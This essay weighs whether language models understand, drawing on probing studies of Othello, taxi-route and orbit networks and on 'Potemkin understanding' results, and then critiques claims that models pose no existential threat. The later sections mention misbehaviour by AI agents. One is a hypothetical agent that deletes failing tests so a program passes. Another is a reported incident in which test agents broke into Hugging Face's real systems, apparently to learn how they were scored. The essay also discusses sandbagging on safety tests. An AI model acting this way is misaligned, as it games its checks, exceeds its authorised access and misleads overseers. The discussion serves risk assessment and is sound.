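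They deliberately don't say whether these models understand language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding, and questions the emphasis on reference. One answer is that if meaning requires a connection to the world, sceptics can no longer assume that a text-trained model lacks one, though they can still ask whether the model uses it. Ellie Pavlick (2023) argues that researchers should settle such questions by studying the models' representations instead of relying on thought experiments alone.

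### Which sense of understanding is at stake

The arguments often miss each other because they concern different things:

| Argument | What it concerns | Could experiments count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Grasp of meaning | No, it assumes perfect performance |
| Block | Whether behaviour is enough for intelligence | No, the machine is imaginary |
| Bender and Koller | Grasp of meaning, and the failures that follow from lacking it | Yes, if they name the tasks in advance |
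| Piantadosi and Hill | Grasp of meaning as a network of concepts | Yes, by examining internal states |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Whether a model's words refer | Hardly, it depends on the theory of reference |
| Mollo and Millière | Whether a model's internal states refer | Partly, by tracing what training did to them |

The octopus lacks both a grasp of meaning and a usable model of catapults, and Bender and Koller treat the second failure as a result of the first. But one could occur without the other. A model trained on text might work out from descriptions how far a rope stretches and how heavy a coconut is, and so give good advice to A, without being able to pick out a coconut on a beach. It would have a usable model of catapults, but whether it grasped the meaning of "coconut" would depend on which theory of meaning is right.

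*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveys the dispute over whether models understand language, and the situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The two halves may disagree less than this suggests, because some may take "non-trivial sense" to mean having a usable model and others to mean grasping meaning. Mitchell and Krakauer don't offer a definition of their own. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) reports that they call for defining "different modes of understanding", and machines may have one that differs from ours.

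None of the replies about networks, names or causes shows that a language model has conscious comprehension. By 2010 Searle was describing the room as an argument about consciousness, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this. The encyclopedia also points out that we say toddlers and dogs understand some words without claiming to know what their experience is like. If understanding requires consciousness, we would need a theory of consciousness to decide whether a language model understands, and there is no agreed theory. But we don't need such a theory to test whether it has a usable model of coconuts and catapults.

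## Experiments that test for understanding

A language model may have learned a usable internal model of its subject, or only which words tend to come next. Its answers often fit both explanations. Some researchers therefore train small networks on subjects simple enough that the researchers know what a correct internal model would contain, then look for it inside the network. Others test whether chatbots can use a concept they have just explained correctly.

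### Reading a game board from a network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Since one move can change many squares, a list of the moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

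The researchers trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random but legal games. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers also trained a new network after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. When tested on games with that opening, it chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time, so memorised games can't explain the result.

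To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they used probes. Each layer of the network turns the moves so far into 512 numbers, called activations. A probe is a separate small program that learns to predict something from these numbers, in this case whether a given square is empty, black or white. The researchers train it on positions for which they know the answer and test it on other positions. A linear probe only computes weighted sums of the activations, while a nonlinear probe can detect more complicated patterns. These were the lowest error rates in any layer:

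| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. A probe on the untrained network did much better, because random calculations preserve some information about which squares the players have used. A probe's accuracy therefore means little unless it is compared with that of the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

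Later work found that the network does store the board in a simple form, although Li and colleagues had concluded otherwise when their linear probes failed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes read the board almost perfectly, according to Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The earlier probes had failed because they were trained to tell whether a disc was black or white, which is not the form in which the network stores that information.

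### Changing the board

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a climate model. A suitable classifier could find jet streams in the model's calculations even if no variable in the model stood for a jet stream, and nobody would say that the model understood jet streams.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations to see how the predicted moves would change. They picked a square, for example one with a white disc, and gradually adjusted the activations until the probe reported a black disc there. They then let the network continue its calculation, repeating the change in every later layer because the next layer would otherwise have partly restored the original colour from the earlier moves.

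If the network did not use the information that the probe had read, its predictions should not have changed to fit the new board. The researchers compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted as mistakes any legal moves left out and any illegal moves included. The intervention reduced the average number of mistakes per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards could not have appeared in the network's training games, so it must have a fairly general way of getting from a board to its legal moves.

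This is good evidence that Othello-GPT has a usable model of the board, at least for finding legal moves. It also partly supplies the mechanism that Krakauer and colleagues require for emergence, since the state of the board's 64 squares predicts the network's moves without reference to its individual weights. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

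The Othello result also counts against the idea that a system trained only on sequences can learn only which items tend to follow one another. But Othello is an unusually easy case, because the moves completely determine the board. By contrast, the telegrams in Bender and Koller's octopus example, however many there are, can't determine everything about the coconuts they describe.

### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

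Making legal moves in a game can be weak evidence that a program has an internal model of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 each. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move in over 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

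The researchers proposed a stricter standard. Let W(q) be the set of continuations that the rules allow from situation q, and M(s) the set that the model allows after sequence s. The model has recovered the rules if M(s) = W(q) for every sequence s that leads to q. This standard gives two tests. The model should allow the same continuations after sequences that lead to the same situation (compression), and different continuations after sequences that lead to different situations (distinction).

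They applied the tests to networks trained on routes through Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections. Each route gave a taxi's starting point and destination, followed by its turns. One network trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with random changes to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. A perfect score on each test is 1.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
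|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between two new points 97% of the time. The researchers then introduced detours by sometimes forcing it to take the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. A driver with a correct map would find another way, but forcing 1% of turns cut the network's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and forcing 10% cut it to 6%.

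Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the routes of the network trained on random walks. It had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. To test whether random errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors did not seem to explain the impossible streets. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

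Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's activations and came to a different conclusion. They could identify the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. To check whether the network used this information, they let the taxi come within one move of its destination, then replaced the activation pattern for its intersection with the pattern for another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the move that would have been right from the substituted intersection. It did so in 8% of cases when they used the patterns of random intersections, and never when they left the pattern unchanged.

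Beckmann and colleagues found that the network often made errors because it lost track of its position. The network represents over 4,500 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. The trips behind the strange map were much longer than those in training, with a median distance of 32 moves instead of nine. On long trips, the signal for the true position could become weaker than another intersection's signal, and the network then chose a turn that was legal somewhere else. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal throughout each trip, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

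The repair was only partial, so the network may have had problems other than losing track of its position. But if the network had no usable map, it is hard to see why changing its encoded position would change its turns so precisely.

The two groups also ask different questions. Vafa and colleagues define recovering the map by what the network outputs, so a network that has a good map but loses track of its position doesn't qualify. Beckmann and colleagues ask what the network represents and whether it uses that representation. The first question matters more to a passenger, but someone who wants to repair the network needs the answer to the second, because a missing map and a weak position signal need different repairs.

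The new analysis didn't find a good map in the networks trained on shortest routes. By the same 90% standard, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% of the intersections in one and 17% in the other. A network that finds the shortest route 97% of the time with such a poor map is stronger evidence than the strange map that prediction can succeed without a correct model.

Vafa and colleagues also tested ordinary language models on puzzles about the seating order of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues left only one possible order. But when different sets of clues left the same orders possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was 0.21. GPT-4 could evidently solve a puzzle without reliably tracking which orders were still possible.

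### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton explained the same orbits by a force, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. His law also applies to problems other than orbits, such as finding an astronaut's weight on the Moon.

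Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which kind of model a network learns from orbits alone. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different simulated solar system. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. This should have been easy if the network had used Newton's law to predict orbits, but its force predictions were poor.

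They next trained the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

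However, the size of the force is a questionable test. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, which barely affects the planet's path around a much heavier sun, so even a physicist could not work out the force from the path alone. Two other results avoid this problem. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces on each planet to the same maximum, so the planet's mass made no difference. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion does depend on both masses, and again found a wrong formula.

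In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate token, so at the start of training, two neighbouring intervals were as unrelated to the network as two random words. The network learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, it could hardly have learned how the force depends on distance.

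Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. Networks that could use many past positions fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, while those restricted to the most recent positions developed internal representations of Newton's forces. Two recent positions are enough for Newton's method, since they give the planet's position and velocity.

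Next-step prediction can therefore lead to either model, and we can't tell from accurate orbits alone which one a network has. Both models can predict orbits, but Kepler's is of little use for calculating forces. Anyone who says that a system has a usable model of planetary motion therefore has to specify what it should be usable for.

In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to play Othello and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had discs of the wrong colour but allowed the same legal moves as the real boards. The original training rewarded only legal moves, so it did little to make the networks distinguish between boards that allow the same ones.

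### Correct definitions and wrong examples

A chatbot that can define a haiku correctly may still be unable to recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, which were fake façades. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. Asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it said that it didn't.

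They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature (such as slant rhyme), game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and psychology (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, write its own examples under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The models gave wrong answers this often:

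| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rates in their paper so that 1 would mean guessing. Their overall figure of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 28% of the examples.

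The researchers conclude that a few exam questions are usually enough to test people's understanding, because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and also write bad haikus. A correct definition rules out this mistake and most others that people make.

In the formal version, an interpretation f of a concept labels each text 1 if it fits the concept and 0 if it doesn't, according to that interpretation. The correct interpretation is f*, and H is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that any f in H that agrees with f* on S must be f*. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on every question in S but is wrong elsewhere, which can happen if models can hold interpretations outside H. Mancoridis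 and colleagues conclude that a test made for people is valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

That condition is stricter than necessary. A test also works for models if they can't pass it using any of the wrong interpretations they actually hold, even if those interpretations are quite unlike human ones. The underlying point is still sound. A high score on a medical exam is good evidence that a person can do related things the exam didn't test, but weaker evidence that a model can.

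The framework also treats a model's interpretation as fixed, so a single wrong classification is enough to show misunderstanding, even if it was a slip. A poet who miscounts the syllables in one line would fail by this standard. In the terms used earlier to discuss ability, the framework attributes every failure of performance to a lack of competence.

The researchers also did not measure how often people who can define these concepts fail to apply them. They give examples of mistakes that no competent person would make, and the missing rhyme is convincing, but other tasks seem harder. The psychology examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. A person could define the sunk cost fallacy perfectly and still disagree with an expert about whether a particular post shows it.

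Another objection is that definitions are easy to memorise, so a correct one may not show understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues tried requiring models to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. This only slightly improved the models' chances of getting ten further questions all right. But that is a hard target, since a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

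They also tested whether models agree with themselves. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether its text was an example. GPT-4o disagreed with itself about 32% of the time, and OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini less than 2% of the time. In another test, models wrote new questions related to one they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. About 33% of o3-mini's grades were wrong, compared with 23% of GPT-4o's. If both tests measured how coherent a model's concepts are, the same model would probably have done better on both.

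Sometimes a model marks a correct answer as wrong. In the paper's example, Claude correctly works out that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then rejects this answer. Mancoridis and colleagues count such cases as misunderstandings too, reasoning that a grader who understood the concept would have accepted the answer.

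All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the failure rates may not apply to the models of late 2026. A useful retest would give the same questions to current models and to people who can define the concepts.

### Adding one way and explaining another

A model can also do something correctly and describe it wrongly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the sum, while another determined from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

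The explanation correctly describes how to add, but not how the model did it. Claude probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add by predicting the answers to sums. People also misdescribe their own skills. For example, many who can ride a bicycle would be wrong about how they stay upright. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence about the process behind an answer. Explaining a concept and applying it may also depend on different parts of the model, which makes the gap between definitions and examples less surprising.

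### Grading understanding by mechanism

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding to try to make sense of such mixed results. They start from the idea, common among philosophers who study knowledge, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They then ask which internal mechanisms could provide such a grasp.

At the lowest level, conceptual understanding, a model connects the different ways a thing can appear. The main example is a feature that Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and it responded most strongly only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its own physical form, Claude claimed to be the bridge. As with Othello-GPT,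 the intervention showed that the feature affected what the model did.

The middle level is understanding of the state of the world. A model at this level connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and may also keep track of changes, as Othello-GPT does. The highest level is principled understanding, in which a compact rule replaces many memorised facts. Some small networks seem to only memorise for a long time, then suddenly begin to solve new cases, usually while becoming simpler inside.

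Beckmann and Queloz think a language model can use an advanced mechanism for one task and a crude shortcut for another, or both at once, so they don't assign a whole model to one level of understanding. This view fits the Potemkin results better than a simple yes or no to whether models understand. It also suggests investigating those results by checking whether a model uses the same features to define slant rhyme as to recognise it.

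Some of Beckmann and Queloz's evidence is weaker than the evidence from interventions. They point out that the directions in which Othello-GPT encodes neighbouring squares lie close together, so a plot of them looks like the board. But Li and colleagues had found a jumbled version of this pattern even in an untrained network, and Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that they did not test whether the model uses the pattern.

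The taxi network also shows that a good mechanism doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In their later paper on that network, Beckmann and colleagues write that neither successful behaviour nor accurate representations are enough to settle whether a model represents its world. They now prefer to ask how well a network performs separate tasks, such as locating itself and finding its way, rather than whether it "has" a world model.

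Testing whether a system grasps meaning is harder than testing whether it has a usable model of something. If Piantadosi and Hill are right that meaning comes largely from a concept's role among other concepts, the bridge feature and its links to San Francisco are direct evidence that Claude grasps some of what "Golden Gate Bridge" means. On the same view, a model that can define slant rhyme but can't recognise it has only part of the concept. The experiments with boards, streets and orbits are less informative about meaning because those networks had no words to understand. Claude's account of carrying the 1 shows that it can use the words of arithmetic correctly. The account doesn't match how Claude did the calculation, but that doesn't show that the words mean nothing to it.

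None of this would persuade Searle. His rulebook could tell the man in the room to keep a grid of 64 squares and update it after every message. If someone secretly changed a square, the man's next reply would change accordingly, as Othello-GPT's did, but he still wouldn't know that the grid had anything to do with a game. The experiments also give no evidence of conscious comprehension, since a system with no conscious experience could keep the grid, lose track of its location in Manhattan or define a haiku.

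## From no new abilities to no existential threat

An existential threat is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future. In August 2024 the University of Bath announced that language models pose no such threat, because Lu and colleagues had found no new reasoning abilities in them. Whether the models understand anything doesn't matter to this argument, since a program can do damage without knowing what its words mean. The reasoning has three steps:

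1. Language models can't master new skills without explicit instruction.
2. They therefore remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe".
3. They therefore pose no existential threat to humanity.

Even if Lu and colleagues are right about new skills, it takes several further assumptions to get from there to safety.

### The fear that the researchers were answering

Harish Tayyar Madabushi said in the announcement that people feared ever bigger models would solve problems nobody could predict, and might in this way acquire hazardous abilities such as reasoning and planning. He said the study showed that it was not valid to fear a model doing something "completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous".

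The study is relevant to that fear, but it removes at most one reason for expecting a catastrophe. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, said in the University of Bath announcement that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all", only that the evidence doesn't support the supposed emergence of thinking skills associated with specific threats. That statement fits the experiments better than the headline does. She also said that "we can control the learning process of LLMs very well after all", which is harder to justify, because the researchers compared models with and without examples and instruction tuning but didn't try to control what a model learned.

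In 2025 Bigoulaeva and colleagues, who include Gurevych and Tayyar Madabushi, wrote that existential concerns are "overstated". That is a weaker claim than "no existential threat", because someone who puts a 1% risk at 10% overstates it. They reason that models extend patterns in their training data and don't make "truly novel inference steps". But many dangerous acts, including most burglaries, need no novel step because they use methods that others invented.

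### Abilities that anyone can request

If a model does complicated things only when someone asks, the user is in control, so whether the model is safe depends on the user. Lu and colleagues classify a success as in-context learning if the prompt contained solved examples, but that label doesn't change the output a criminal gets by supplying the examples.

The University of Bath acknowledged that models could be misused, and Tayyar Madabushi mentioned fake news and fraud, neither of which is likely to end humanity. But the harm from misuse depends on how much a model can do on request, and the study didn't establish an upper limit on that. It set aside most cases where models succeeded at what they were asked to do, because those successes didn't count as emergent.

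People do make dangerous requests of language models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company's account doesn't establish how much Claude helped the scientists or what they intended.

Developers also can't be sure they know everything a model will do on request. In a review of its safety policy in 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting or generating many answers and keeping the best. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. Still, if a developer can leave out well-known techniques, users may well find prompts that no tester has tried.

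### Goals and the steps towards them

An instruction usually names a goal and leaves the steps open. This matters most for agents, which are models that act repeatedly through tools such as a web browser. If a programmer tells an agent to make a program pass its tests, the agent could delete the tests that fail. That would arguably satisfy the instruction, although the programmer never asked for it.

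In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents, the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the incident as a case of models breaking rules or bypassing safeguards while pursuing assigned goals.

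The incident is evidence against "controllable", but not against the finding about new abilities. OpenAI was testing for hacking skills, so it was no surprise that the agents had some, though it was a surprise where they used them. Lu and colleagues scored answers to set questions, a method that could never have revealed this kind of behaviour.

Tayyar Madabushi could fairly reply that his theory doesn't cover such systems, since in 2025 he and his co-authors excluded agents and models with tools from their claims. But a theory that excludes agents can't support a headline about AI in general, because companies now sell many of their models as agents.

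In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. CNA reports that the models are now supposed to work out what people intend and value instead of just following instructions literally. OpenAI added that its models don't yet fully do this. The revision suggests that the company doesn't think obedience to instructions is enough for control.

### Abilities that developers train on purpose

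Lu and colleagues didn't count abilities that developers train into a model directly. Developers train models to write software and do research because these abilities are useful, but some of them are also hazardous.

GPT-6 Astra is an example. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that internal tests of the unreleased model showed significant advances in cybersecurity and in programming as an agent. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top level in its risk framework. By 1 September the company had more evidence. *Path to Astra* reports that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws in many strongly defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. The danger to the owners of those systems is the same whether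 reinforcement learning created these skills or only made them reliable.

Deliberate training doesn't make the results fully predictable, either. OpenAI published its August warning one day after reaching its conclusion, which it based on tests from the previous few days. It also paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. Its engineers presumably wanted a model that was better at programming, but they still had to test the finished model to find out how good it was at breaking into computer systems.

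### If hazards came only on request

If hazardous abilities appeared only when someone asked for them, testers could search for such an ability by requesting it in many different ways, without worrying that it might appear unasked elsewhere. Developers could concentrate on screening requests and deciding whom to trust. A model that never planned without being told to couldn't plan to hide its abilities. A catastrophe would then usually require a person who wanted one or was careless in setting the model's goal, so surprises would be rarer and misuse would be the larger concern.

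Tayyar Madabushi would then have a point in complaining that talk of extinction "diverts attention from the genuine issues". The July incident doesn't refute this part of his view, because the agents were pursuing a goal that people had given them.

Developers don't count on it, though. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". The Bath announcement was meant to dispel a similar fear. Anthropic was less worried in 2024. It had promised to test with a safety margin, so that a model would trigger a warning well before it became dangerous, but one set of its tests had not been designed to establish this margin. The company judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time.

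So the dispute over emergent abilities affects how companies test their models. A company that expects smooth progress can test at intervals and estimate abilities between tests. If it expects jumps, it has to test more often and can't rely on the previous model's results.

### Thresholds that ignore where an ability came from

The companies' own risk frameworks don't ask whether an ability is emergent. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a threshold describes something that an AI system might help a person do, or might do on its own, that would meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it requires them even during development. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are similar, as this simplified comparison shows:

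| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating them | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use them |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without human intervention | Lets a well-funded team do without one of the world's few leading specialists |
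| AI research | High: like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates the research | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |

None of these definitions mentions model size, worked examples in the prompt or the stage of training that produced the ability. A model that only reproduced patterns from its training text could still cross the threshold for known weapons. In this respect, the frameworks are closest to the orthodox analysis of ability, under which a model can do a task if it succeeds reliably in some conditions.

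The threshold for known weapons also concerns what a person can do with a model, not what the model can do alone. Harding and Sharadin distinguish the two, writing that even if a model can't create malware, inexperienced programmers might still be able to create it by using the model. Their conditional analysis covers only what the model itself can do.

### Uplift and its baselines

Risk assessors use the term "uplift" for the difference a model makes to a person's chance of succeeding at a task. If the chance is p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, the uplift is p₁ − p₀. Suppose 20 out of 100 beginners can install a thermostat using a manual and a search engine, and 35 out of 100 can when they also have a chatbot. The uplift is 15 percentage points, even though the chatbot can't install a thermostat itself. A model can also do very well on an exam about thermostats but provide no uplift,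 if the manual already contains everything the beginners need.

The result depends on what the comparison group may use. Suppose three successive chatbots raise the beginners' success rate from 20% to 25%, then 30%, then 35%. Each adds only five points to the one before, so a company could release all three as harmless. But the last one adds 15 points compared with the manual and search engine. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. For known weapons, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

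Uplift also depends on who is using the model. A model may help a novice a great deal but a specialist not at all. It may also be able to help specialists in ways that a novice would not know to ask for. In 2025 Anthropic introduced a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The current version instead describes a team that has millions of dollars but lacks a rare expert. This is more specific, and it identifies missing expertise as the obstacle a model would have to remove.

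### Who has to prove what

The researchers in Bath and Darmstadt looked for evidence that models have new abilities and concluded that there was none. In August 2026 OpenAI looked for evidence that Astra lacked a dangerous ability, and acted because it couldn't find enough. The same inconclusive result would lead to opposite conclusions under these two approaches. A scientist who claims a discovery should have to prove it, but for a bridge we usually require evidence that it is safe.

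The more cautious approach is hard to apply because a company can't prove that no prompt would bring out an ability, so it must decide how much testing is enough. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the thresholds for automating AI research, but it wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. The company also says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so the definitions in the table are clearer than the methods for applying them.

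A model may also score low because of "sandbagging", in which it does worse in a safety test than it would in real conditions. OpenAI monitors for this and, where it is a concern, plans to find a way around it or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. On the conditional analysis, a sandbagging model isn't trying, so its low score would not be evidence that it lacks the ability.

OpenAI has since proposed a more objective measure. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want shared limits, based on perplexity and other tests, on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and equals e^loss, where the loss is the average training penalty per token. A model with a perplexity of 9 predicts about as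 well as one that always gives the actual next token a probability of one in nine.

Perplexity avoids the artificial jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues blamed on exact-match scoring. Du and colleagues' results give some support to using it to track abilities, because several abilities appeared in their models only once the loss had fallen below about 2.2 (a perplexity of 9). But they had to test the models to find out which abilities appeared there, and nobody can tell from a perplexity of 5 or 6 alone whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems.

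OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexities are also hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reports. The second weakness is serious because much of reasoning models' skill comes from training that rewards right answers rather than better predictions. OpenAI has published perplexities for its own models, but outsiders can't check them because it used internal code to compute them.

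### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what models can do when someone does ask. In April 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued progress on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text, and significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. In 3 out of 10 attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and took over the whole network, which no model had done before.

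In May, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed the attack in 6 out of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 out of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation in 3 out of 10 attempts. No model had finished that simulation before.

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance. A small improvement could also produce it, as in the earlier example of a 50-step task. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the success rate per step would have to rise only from 96.3% to 98.4% for the share of attacks completed to go from 30% to 60%. Danger can therefore be hard to predict even when progress is smooth. AISI noted that notable jumps don't always require a new model release, because later versions of the same model can also change AISI's estimates.

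These results are evidence that language models can carry out long, complicated plans. They don't show emergence, because the tests can't show whether the skill came from scale or from deliberate training. AISI set the goal, so the results are mainly relevant to misuse.

They also overstate what the model could do to a well-run company. According to The Decoder, the simulated network had no active defenders and no security monitoring. A model with a 30% chance per attempt has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and in the simulation a failed attempt only uses computing time. On a real network, the first failure might set off an alarm. So whether pass@1 or pass@10 is the right measure of the danger depends on how well the network is defended.

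### A trial with 153 novices

For biology, however, the best evidence points against uplift. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of laboratory work with 153 novices and found no significant uplift from language models on the primary endpoint, the main outcome the researchers had chosen to measure.

A trial like this measures the uplift that the thresholds concern more directly than an exam does, because it includes the novices' mistakes, their clumsiness with equipment and their failure to ask the right questions. A model can answer difficult biology questions and still be of little use to a novice who doesn't know what to ask. The result is therefore a good reason not to infer uplift from benchmark scores.

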